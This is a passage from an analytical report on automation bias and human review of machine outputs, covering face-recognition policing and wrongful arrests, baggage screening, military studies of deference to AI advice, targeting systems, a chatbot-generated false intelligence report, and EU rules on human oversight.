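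The way the police organised the work contributed a lot to what Fussey and Murray call a "presumption to intervene". Officers on the street sometimes stood so close to the cameras that colleagues had only seconds to compare the images before the person walked past. The control room sometimes radioed a description while still discussing the match, and officers tried to stop the person every time. When those in the van disagreed, the policy was to intervene.

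On the last day, officers on the street had handheld devices that showed the alerts, and they made the decision themselves in at least five cases. Three of those cases involved the wrong person. One was a 14-year-old in school uniform, whom five plainclothes officers surrounded and led by the wrists into a side street. Careful human review would have prevented some of the errors and added others. The control room later judged the match with the 14-year-old not credible, but on the same day it also rejected a correct match, and police arrested the wanted person only because officers on the street had ignored the rejection.

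A higher threshold might have helped more than better reviewing. The report lists scores for Soho and Romford, where all nine people wrongly stopped had scores of 0.60 or less, while six of the eight people correctly stopped had scores of at least 0.61. A threshold of 0.61 would have spared those nine people but missed two correct matches. The numbers are tiny, and a good threshold is easy to find afterwards, so this shows only that the trade-off was worth testing. The Metropolitan Police has since expanded its use of the technology rapidly, according to a London Assembly statement (2026) about a critical report by Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member. The trials do not show how accurate its current system is.

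### Wrongful arrests

Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which works on police governance, counts at least 16 known wrongful arrests in the United States after a face match, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?* (2026). Nobody knows how many other people police have wrongly arrested this way or how many searches led to the right person. The known cases help explain how such arrests happen but don't show how often. Many of the details below come from pending lawsuits.

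Some arrests involve an officer mistaking two different people's faces for one person's. In others, the officer never checks whether the person could have committed the crime. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes the clearest example of the second kind, the case of a man it calls Nick. Someone impersonating Nick had taken photographs of him from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer posing as a child. Face recognition correctly identified the man in the photographs as Nick, so even a perfect ability to compare faces would not have helped him. Police did not do the work that would have led them to the sender.

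Dillon's case seems to involve both. The suspect had approached a child in a McDonald's more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. Dillon told an officer by phone that he had a distinctive scar from his hairline to his nose. An employee had described the suspect as a regular customer, but a search of number-plate cameras found no trace of Dillon's car in the area. Police arrested him anyway, after an employee, possibly the same one, picked his photograph from a line-up.

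A line-up is much weaker as independent evidence when a face search has supplied the suspect. An innocent suspect would not normally look more like the culprit than the others in the line-up. But a face search selects people because they look like the culprit, so an honest witness may well pick the same wrong person as the software. In Detroit, a carjacking victim picked Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, from a line-up police put together after a face search. Ed White's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025) reports that a judge dismissed her lawsuit because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

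A police officer in Reno arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's facial recognition system matched him to a man the casino had banned, even though Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* (2026), the officer suspected that Killinger had an accomplice in the state's motor vehicle department. The officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened. Telling him to check the documents would not have helped, because he had already looked at this evidence and explained it away.

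Fortune (2025) reports that The Washington Post examined eight wrongful arrests and found that some officers seemed to treat the software's suggestions as facts. According to Slashdot's *Arrested by AI*, the newspaper found that police failed to collect key evidence in five cases, ignored suspects' physical characteristics in three and relied on problematic witness statements in six. This suggests that poor investigation was at least as common as poor perception, though a reporter can document a missing alibi check more easily than what an officer saw in a photograph.

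Police do not always defer to a match. In 2025, a woman used false identity cards to steal from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. Clearview AI's software matched her to Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. According to Lipps's lawsuit, West Fargo police saw the match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Fargo police obtained a warrant, and Lipps spent more than five months in jail. Lipps also says in the lawsuit that she has a neck tattoo and the woman in the footage did not. Both forces had the same match, so the software alone cannot explain the arrest.

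Written rules have a mixed record. Detroit police now refuse to arrest anyone solely because of a face match or a line-up that came from one. Without the second rule, an officer could satisfy the first by having a witness pick the matched person from a line-up. Reno had no policy on face recognition. In Florence, Kentucky, police policy treated face recognition as a source of leads only, but a detective still obtained a warrant for Alain Vizcay Osorio over a bad cheque. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that Osorio had a different head shape, haircut and complexion from the man on the bank's video, and that he was at work in Nebraska at the time. He spent about two weeks in custody in January 2025. In November 2026, a federal judge allowed his lawsuit to proceed, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports.

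### Why screeners miss rare targets

Airport screeners search X-ray images for knives, guns and explosives, but almost every bag is harmless. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images loosely modelled on this task. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. A similar effect occurs when people compare faces. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about 25 per cent of mismatched pairs when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50 per cent when only a tenth were.

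People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner. They also want stronger evidence before they report a target, which can be quite rational. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, a screener should stop a bag only when:

*likelihood ratio of the evidence > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)*

Here *p* is the share of bags that contain a target. Suppose 100 of 1,000 bags contain one, and the screener's sensitivity is *d′* = 2. If she uses the criterion that would suit a set in which half the bags contain targets, she misses 16 targets and stops 143 harmless bags, making 159 errors in total. If she uses the criterion that minimises errors for this set, she misses 54 targets and stops 16 harmless bags, making 70 errors in total. The second criterion more than halves her errors, but she misses over three times as many targets.

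That would be sensible if the two errors mattered equally. If missing a target is nine times as bad as stopping a harmless bag, she should go back to the first criterion, and missing a bomb is far more than nine times as bad. But a screener cannot easily ignore how rarely she finds anything, and every needless search annoys a passenger in front of her. Airports partly counter this by inserting images of fictional threats into the scans.

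Some of the laboratory effect may come from haste. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. But when Michael Van Wert and colleagues (2009) used more realistic baggage images, many misses remained even though people could correct their answers. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) also found the effect in newly trained airport screeners, so it is not limited to students with nothing at stake.

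### Automated explosives detection

Software that looks for explosives is not affected by boredom or by a long run of safe bags. Nicole Hättenschwiler and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in Airport Security X-ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, tested such software with working screeners at two international airports. In one arrangement, the software marked a suspicious area and the screener decided whether to clear the alarm. In another, an alarm automatically sent the bag for further inspection. The screeners also worked without the software for comparison.

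Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, and the aid improved only their detection of bare explosives, which lack telltale parts such as wires and a detonator. The aid helped screeners with less than a year in the job find more of both. Detection was best when an alarm automatically led to an inspection, though there were slightly more false alarms, because screeners who can dismiss false alarms can also dismiss true ones by mistake.

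In *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*, David Huegli, Sarah Merks and Adrian Schwaninger (2020) examined how an automated aid's reliability affects professional screeners. Screeners were less willing to follow alarms when more of them were false, so they dismissed some true ones. This reaction is understandable, since bombs are so rare that almost every alarm is false, but dismissing a true alarm could let a bomb through.

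For explosives, this is a good reason not to let screeners clear alarms themselves. An unnecessary bag search takes a few minutes and usually resolves the alarm. The same rule would be indefensible for a face match that leads to an arrest, because an innocent person can spend months in jail before anyone establishes who they are.

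## How do soldiers and intelligence analysts treat machine advice?

Air defence crews identify aircraft as friendly or enemy by comparing what a sensor shows them with the known features of each. They may have only seconds, and a mistake can kill everyone on board. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a simplified version of this task to study how people treat machine advice in military decisions. About 9,000 adults took part in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

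### Friendly or enemy?

Participants learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by a few features, such as the shape of the wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and could not see all of the aircraft's features clearly.

After each answer, a "team member" usually offered its own identification, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. In about one round in nine, the participant received no advice and the first answer was final.

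Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Advice that is correct in a random half of rounds will contradict a person about half the time, however good she is at the task. So if participants changed their answers only when the advice contradicted them, they followed it in a little under half of those rounds.

This much deference to useless advice is easier to understand given the participants' own performance. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given them 2.5. Someone who does hardly better than chance has good reason to follow an adviser with extensive testing behind it. Like the volunteers who saw Howard and colleagues' face labels, these participants had no way of knowing that the advice contained no information.

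Describing the AI as well tested raised the rate of switching by only 1.7 percentage points, while the harder rounds raised it by 3.5. Skill mattered more, as people who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers over 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for people who had got them all right. When the adviser was well tested, participants switched most often on the human analyst's advice, but when it was still in testing they switched more often on the AI's, perhaps because they thought even an unfinished algorithm would make fewer mistakes than a half-trained analyst.

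### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how people's reliance on AI varies with their knowledge of it. They expected a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Complete beginners would distrust AI, people with a little knowledge would trust it too much, and people with a lot would know when to question it. To test this, they scored each person's background in AI using a two-question quiz, exposure to the topic, and experience with programming and AI products.

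They then estimated how likely someone was to change an answer after AI advice:

| Type of background | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curves have the predicted shape, but most of them are shallow, and the fall at the end depends on very few people. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants got full marks on the quiz. The combined curve comes from this equation, in which *b* is the background score and the constant covers everything else:

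*log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289b − 1.547b²*

Predicted reliance peaks at *b* = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so for most of them the equation predicts slightly more reliance with slightly more background. The 16 per cent in the last row appears to belong to a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest scores anyone achieved, the equation gives about 19 per cent, nearly the same as for beginners. The averages without adjustments for factors such as age and country peak at a lower score, near the mean of 0.22.

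These rates are also hard to read as bias, because Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, whether it corrected a mistake or created one. A person who switches 25 per cent of the time may be too trusting or may know that she is bad at identifying aircraft, while someone who switches 16 per cent of the time may be ignoring good advice.

A smaller analysis in the appendix comes closer to measuring good judgement. It counts only switches that corrected a mistake or replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and it separates participants who got at least three practice rounds right from those who got fewer. In the weaker group, corrections made up about half of these switches among people with little background in AI, no better than chance, and nearly 70 per cent among those with the most background. This supports a link between knowledge of AI and better use of it more strongly than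 the curve does, though Horowitz and Kahn found the improvement mainly in the weaker group.

### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. They wanted to know whether future officers would trust AI too much, perhaps because the pace of battle had taught them to value speed, or whether their training would make them more careful.

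The main comparison covers only AI advice in the five easier rounds, when participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of following wrong advice, when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

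The last row is about twice as high as the second because it has a different denominator. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the rounds in the first row, including those in which the AI was right, so nobody could have followed wrong advice. The 8.3 and 18.2 per cent are estimates for only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, about half of the total. If the AI had been wrong in exactly half of each group's rounds, the cadets' 20 errors would be 7.8 per cent of 258 rounds, and the civilians' 143 errors would be 18.0 per cent of 796. The small remaining differences come from leaving out people with missing answers and from adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI.

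The second set of figures is better for judging how people respond to a machine's mistakes, but it still includes rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake. Reliance, as Guo and colleagues use the term, requires a disagreement between the person and the machine. If first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds (77 per cent of the time for cadets and 52 per cent for civilians), then cadets followed wrong advice in about 11 per cent of disagreements and civilians in about 35 per cent. This estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but it suggests that the real gap in reliance may be wider than the published figures imply.

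The figures for rejecting correct advice are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues defined following advice as changing an answer to match it, so a cadet who correctly identified an aircraft and kept her answer after the AI gave the same one did not follow the advice. The counts appear to include such cases as rejections, since the civilians' count of 718 would otherwise mean that they rejected about 90 per cent of the correct advice they got. Most of the cadets' 229 "rejections" were probably cases of agreement, because cadets were usually right to begin with.

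Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice, and that cadets were no less averse to algorithms than civilians. Both conclusions are doubtful. If more of the cadets' cases than the civilians' were really agreement, the cadets rejected correct advice that contradicted them less often than civilians did, a difference that doesn't show in the nearly equal percentages.

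### Was it the training?

West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this may be why they made fewer errors. There is also some evidence that the cadets were sensibly cautious, since they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 per cent). The civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7 against 11.4 per cent). These rates are, without explanation, only about half as high as those in the study's summary statistics, but the contrast between the groups is clear.

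Cadets also seem to combine enthusiasm with doubt. They were more likely than civilians to find AI exciting and to see many good uses for it. But a larger share of cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, by a margin of 7 percentage points, while civilians agreed by a margin of 27 points.

The simplest alternative explanation is that cadets were better at identifying aircraft. Someone who has to choose between two answers, and knows nothing else about the case, should follow an adviser only if it is right more often than she is. A cadet who is right 77 per cent of the time therefore needs a more accurate adviser than a civilian who is right 52 per cent of the time, who should follow almost any competent one. Two equally sensible people could treat the same advice differently, and the civilian would follow more of its mistakes.

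Kahn and colleagues tried to rule out skill as the explanation by adjusting for practice scores. After the adjustment, cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 0.39 times the civilians' (95 per cent interval roughly 0.19 to 0.81). But five practice rounds are too few to measure anyone's skill well. If every civilian had guessed in every round, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 25, so most of the variation between civilians could have been luck. Adjusting for such a poor measure removes only part of skill's effect.

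Effort may matter too. Civilians who rushed through the survey would score near 50 per cent in practice and sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one. The cadets were volunteers from a compulsory course and had more reason to care about telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

The adjusted analysis also casts doubt on the idea that learning about AI protects people from its errors, since participants' background in AI made no detectable difference to how often they followed wrong advice. West Point might still help in other ways, such as by teaching cadets to make decisions under pressure, but the study cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of selective admissions.

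The surveys were also three years apart. The civilians answered in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on familiarity with technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is right about skill, but the study is about trust. By May 2025, many young civilians had used a chatbot and seen it make confident mistakes. That might have made them warier of machine advice or more used to accepting it, and it would take a new civilian survey to find out.

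Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* overstates the evidence, because the study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. Horowitz, one of the researchers, told the outlet more cautiously that training "could be effective", and that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The experiment also tested only commission errors. Participants could not revise their answers in rounds without advice, so the experiment could not test whether they became careless when the AI gave none. This is a large gap for air defence crews, because a system that fails to report an incoming missile may do more harm than one that mislabels an aircraft. Skitka's students often missed events that their aid failed to report, and it is unknown whether cadets would do better.

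### Experienced professionals

Logg, Minson and Moore found that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. They also tested professionals who worked on national security for the US government and made forecasts regularly. These professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than the lay people did, and this made them less accurate.

This is firmer evidence of under-reliance than the West Point figures, because it shows that giving the advice more weight would have helped. But it may not show a dislike of machines in particular, since the professionals also gave little weight to advice from other people. Friedman found that officials from NATO allies and partners were badly overconfident in their own judgements, and an overconfident forecaster will discount advice from anyone. The sample of professionals was also small, and they had time to think and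 were not under fire.

The experiments give little support to the idea that military and intelligence staff are especially prone to obey a machine, though they leave out most of what makes the real work hard. Accidents involve the pressure that the experiments lack, but there is usually no record of what the people involved believed at the time.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third friendly-fire incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired at it.

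Patriot can identify and rank threats by itself. An operator must approve each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues treat the shootdowns as a case of automation bias that the US Army built into its procedures. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said its training relied on "rote drills" at the expense of judgement. In some of the incidents, however, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator approved a launch against a target that Patriot had misidentified.

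The machine's error is well established. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found a chain of human and technical failures. It criticised the displays, the software and how the Army operated the system. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado also pointed to a probable fault in the equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly.

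It is less clear how biased the operators themselves were. An operator who believed that a missile was about to hit her battery, and whose training told her to engage early, had strong reasons to approve the launch. If the Army had taught her to trust the system more than its accuracy warranted, the mistake was mostly the Army's. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues similarly attribute such errors to decisions by senior officers rather than to an individual operator's bias.

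The Army also had reason to know that conditions had changed. Many coalition aircraft were flying over Iraq, while Iraq fired few missiles. With so many friendly aircraft on radar, even a very low false-positive rate could produce a fatal mistake. Operators' faith in Patriot came partly from its reputation in the 1991 Gulf War, but Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that the system destroyed few Iraqi missiles in that war, if any.

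### The USS Vincennes

The US Navy's AEGIS system does much the same job as Patriot, but the Navy relied more on its sailors. Several sailors would help identify a single aircraft, even when the system could do so by itself. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf, the AEGIS cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian fighter.

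AEGIS correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending and military. The Vincennes incident is therefore the standard military example of people making a mistake by departing from a system's correct output. The West Point study describes it as algorithm aversion and argues that the crew rejected the system's identification.

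The earlier account in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which is more cautious and probably better, suggests that the crew did not seem to recognise what the system was showing them. To reject an output, a person has to notice it and decide against it. The Vincennes crew were under attack, had been warned of an Iranian assault that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. They may have seen what they expected to see, like the airline pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that the simulator had never shown.

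The screen also did not simply identify the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and operators had to compare successive altitude readings to tell whether it was climbing. The official investigation concluded that one operator had probably picked up a military code from a different aircraft at the airport Flight 655 had just left. On that account, the crew were misled partly because they attributed a real signal to the wrong aircraft. Trusting AEGIS more would have helped only if they had known which of its readings to believe.

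Kahn and colleagues use the two cases to argue that an organisation can build in too much or too little trust in a machine. The comparison is useful, but two accidents in different wars cannot show how much the services' policies mattered. The Navy's distrust of the machine also did not make it cautious about shooting. A 1991 Navy training document warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft could fail, yet sailors were to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came.

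### Lavender

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military was using an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. He based his account on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, although the military knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. They said an officer often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

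The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. In a footnote to the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues also challenge the early reports. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they judge that the claim that reviews lasted seconds was probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were prepared to accept.

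Nobody disputes that the system exists, but its role and the length of the reviews are still contested. The public evidence is mostly anonymous testimony and official denials, and outsiders cannot inspect the records needed to settle the dispute.

The footnote does not rule out that the system caused wrongful deaths. If commanders accepted a 10 per cent error rate and let officers approve names after a brief look, an officer who did so was following policy, whether or not she trusted Lavender. Training her to be more sceptical would do little to prevent such deaths unless her commanders also changed the policy.

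What a reviewer checks matters as much as how long the review takes. Suppose a system marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 5 of those 100 are women. An officer who checks only that each target is a man can catch at most 5 errors and will leave 95 innocent men on the list, even if she spends ten minutes on each name. A rule requiring human judgement over the use of force achieves little if the officer is asked to judge only whether the target is a man.

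### Maven and the Minab school

The American equivalent that has attracted the most attention is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to give commanders information within minutes that had once taken hours or days.

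Such savings could come from automating clerical work, which would leave people more time to think about each target, or from having fewer people look at each one. The staffing figures alone don't show which happened.

In 2026, a strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Maven was reportedly used in the war, so it is reasonable to ask whether the system contributed to the strike, but its role is unproven. Even if the military used Maven throughout the campaign, that would not establish that the system proposed this target, much less that an officer accepted the proposal against other evidence.

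A school can end up on a target list without any failure of AI. In a hypothetical case, an intelligence database might still list a building as part of a military base years after it became a school. Maven might display that entry, but a printed list would too. An officer who approved the strike would have trusted the agency's records, and better computer vision would have helped only if somebody used it to check them. To call the strike a case of automation bias, investigators would need to know what Maven showed, what else the officers could see, and whether anyone would have chosen the same target without Maven.

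### A false report about a Chinese ship

The clearest recent case of undue reliance in intelligence work involves a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported it for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship.

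Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarizes CNN's account, in which an analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

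Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered the mistake. One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

The second use of AI may have mattered more than the first. A chatbot's answer is recognizable on an analyst's screen, and a colleague who saw it might ask where it came from. Once the answer was formatted as an official report, readers had little reason to ask, because military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable.

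Readers usually have good reason to trust a report in the standard format. Suppose an analyst takes two days to write one, mostly checking sources, and readers have learned over the years that 95 of every 100 such reports are sound. They come to trust the format because it goes with the checking. If AI can produce the same format in two minutes, an unchecked claim looks exactly like a checked one, and readers' habit of trusting the format makes them too trusting.

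The readers' mistake was different from the analyst's. The analyst knew the answer came from a machine and apparently had the manifest information to check it against. "Commission error" describes the analyst's mistake well, if the analyst could have spotted the problem. The officials who prepared to board the ship may not have known that AI was involved. They relied too much on an automated output, but perhaps only because they thought a human colleague had written it. Warning them not to trust AI would not have helped unless someone had also told them which reports it had helped to write.

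The mixture of sources could have made things worse, because a report that cites both public information and intercepted signals seems to have two independent sources that agree. If the chatbot invented the agreement, a reader who gave it extra weight would be counting one mistake as two pieces of evidence.

CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The distinction may not matter much. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior official as saying that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has said which checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had misread the evidence.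 Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the original intelligence came from, answered CNN's questions.

Many outlets have repeated the story, but they all rely on CNN's anonymous sources, so the repetition adds no confirmation. CNN had at least four sources, and they agreed on the main events. The claim that a war was close is one person's opinion. Boarding a Chinese ship and finding harmless cargo would have been a serious incident, but it would not necessarily have led to fighting.

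The conditions CNN's sources described could easily produce more such errors. Different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools, with no single set of rules for verifying the output. Veteran officials said that AI has increased the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily. Access has also grown fast, with more than 1.3 million people using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, in about five months, according to TechRadar. However, The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* points out that nobody has shown that the analyst used GenAI.mil.

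*How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, in The Indian Express, reports that one source told CNN similar false outputs had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. This account does not show how often analysts miss them. Errors that an analyst catches early rarely become news, and neither do errors that nobody catches. The ship incident became news because officials found the mistake at a frighteningly late stage, but in time to stop the operation. To estimate how many other false claims are in circulation, an agency would have to check a random sample of finished reports, including those that caused no alarm, against their original sources.

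## Do legal duties of human review prevent undue deference?

Governments that let officials use risk scores, face matches or machine-selected targets often promise that a person will examine the output before it takes effect. Several laws now require this review. They mostly regulate whether a person takes part in the decision, which is much easier to check than whether that person judges the output independently.

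### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for policing, migration and border control, such as software that assesses the risk a traveller poses. The supplier must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.

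An officer can be fully aware of automation bias and still follow a wrong score. Article 14 neither limits how often this may happen nor requires anyone to measure it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticise the Act for putting the Article 14 duty on suppliers, although automation bias also depends on the setting in which people use a system. A supplier cannot control how many travellers an officer must process in an hour. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring the agency to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article mentions algorithm aversion, though the duty to help people interpret outputs correctly could cover it.

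The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. An intelligence service can therefore use a system without following Article 14, while a police force using the same software against ordinary crime must follow it.

Article 14's duties have not started to apply, even to the police, so nobody can yet measure their effect on officials' decisions. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment that took effect that July had postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems such as police and border tools, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

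### Two people for one face match

The Act's most specific rule on review concerns remote biometric identification, such as picking out a wanted person's face in a crowd. An agency may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

In the experiment described earlier, passport officers accepted 14 per cent of photographs that showed somebody else. If two such officers made their mistakes independently, both would accept only about 2 per cent (0.14 × 0.14). The rule would also reject some correct matches. If each officer wrongly rejected 10 per cent of them, the pair would reject 19 per cent.

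The two reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a pair of faces that fools one person often fools another, and an officer who knows that her colleague has already said yes may look less carefully. The Act's preamble allows one of the two to be the person operating the system, and suggests that automatic logs of the two verifications could be enough. Such logs would show that two people pressed a button, but not whether both compared the faces.

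EU or national lawmakers can also waive the requirement for a second person in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. These are the main security uses of the technology. The two-person rule does not cover a passport gate that only checks whether a traveller matches her own document, since that is not remote identification under the Act. The Act separately forbids police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output of a remote identification system, but a single officer's check might be enough to comply.

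### When does a score count as the decision?

An older EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive (2016), uses "solely" in the same way. It covers police and criminal justice bodies, and its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. National law can make exceptions, but must then provide safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene.

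Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that many discrimination risks are similar whether a decision is fully or partly automated, because people may follow a computer's recommendation blindly or use it to reduce their own responsibility. If a single click by an officer were enough to take a decision outside Article 11, the law would offer the least protection where officers deferred most to the computer. European data protection authorities anticipated this problem in their guidance on a similar ban in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

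In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed asked the agency how it had calculated her credit score, and it gave her only general information. SCHUFA argued that it merely produced scores and the banks made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not have got an explanation from either of them, since the bank did not know how the score worked and the agency could say it had made no decision.

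The ruling interprets the GDPR, which does not govern police work on crime, so it does not directly settle what Article 11 means. But the two bans have similar wording, and a court could apply the same reasoning to a police score that officers nearly always follow.

Applying the SCHUFA ruling requires evidence of the score's influence on the decision. In that case, the German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. This finding shows only how often decisions agreed with the score. Such agreement is fairly good evidence of influence when a lender knows little else about an applicant, but weaker evidence when a police officer has also read a file and interviewed someone. Even a strong influence need not be undue. The ruling therefore helps to ensure that somebody is accountable for a score, but does little to distinguish good reliance from bad.

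### What the Court required for passenger data

The Court had already said more about the quality of review in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a Belgian human rights group's challenge to the collection of air passengers' data. Under EU law, national units compare records such as itineraries and payment details with police databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff have to review every match individually before passing it on.

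The Court noted that at least five of every six people the automated comparison identified in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. This reflects poorly on the software, but it is fairly good evidence that the reviewers did not simply accept its matches. Many of the false matches were probably easy to reject, for example because a passenger shared a suspect's name but not their date of birth. The figure also depends on the reviewers' own judgement, so it cannot show how many of the matches they passed on were harmless people, or how many real suspects they rejected.

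The Court upheld the system subject to strict limits. Member states must give reviewers clear rules, including objective criteria for deciding whether a match points to a person who may be involved in such crimes. Units must document their reviews so others can check that they were lawful. If the reviewer's result differs from the software's, authorities must prefer the reviewer's.

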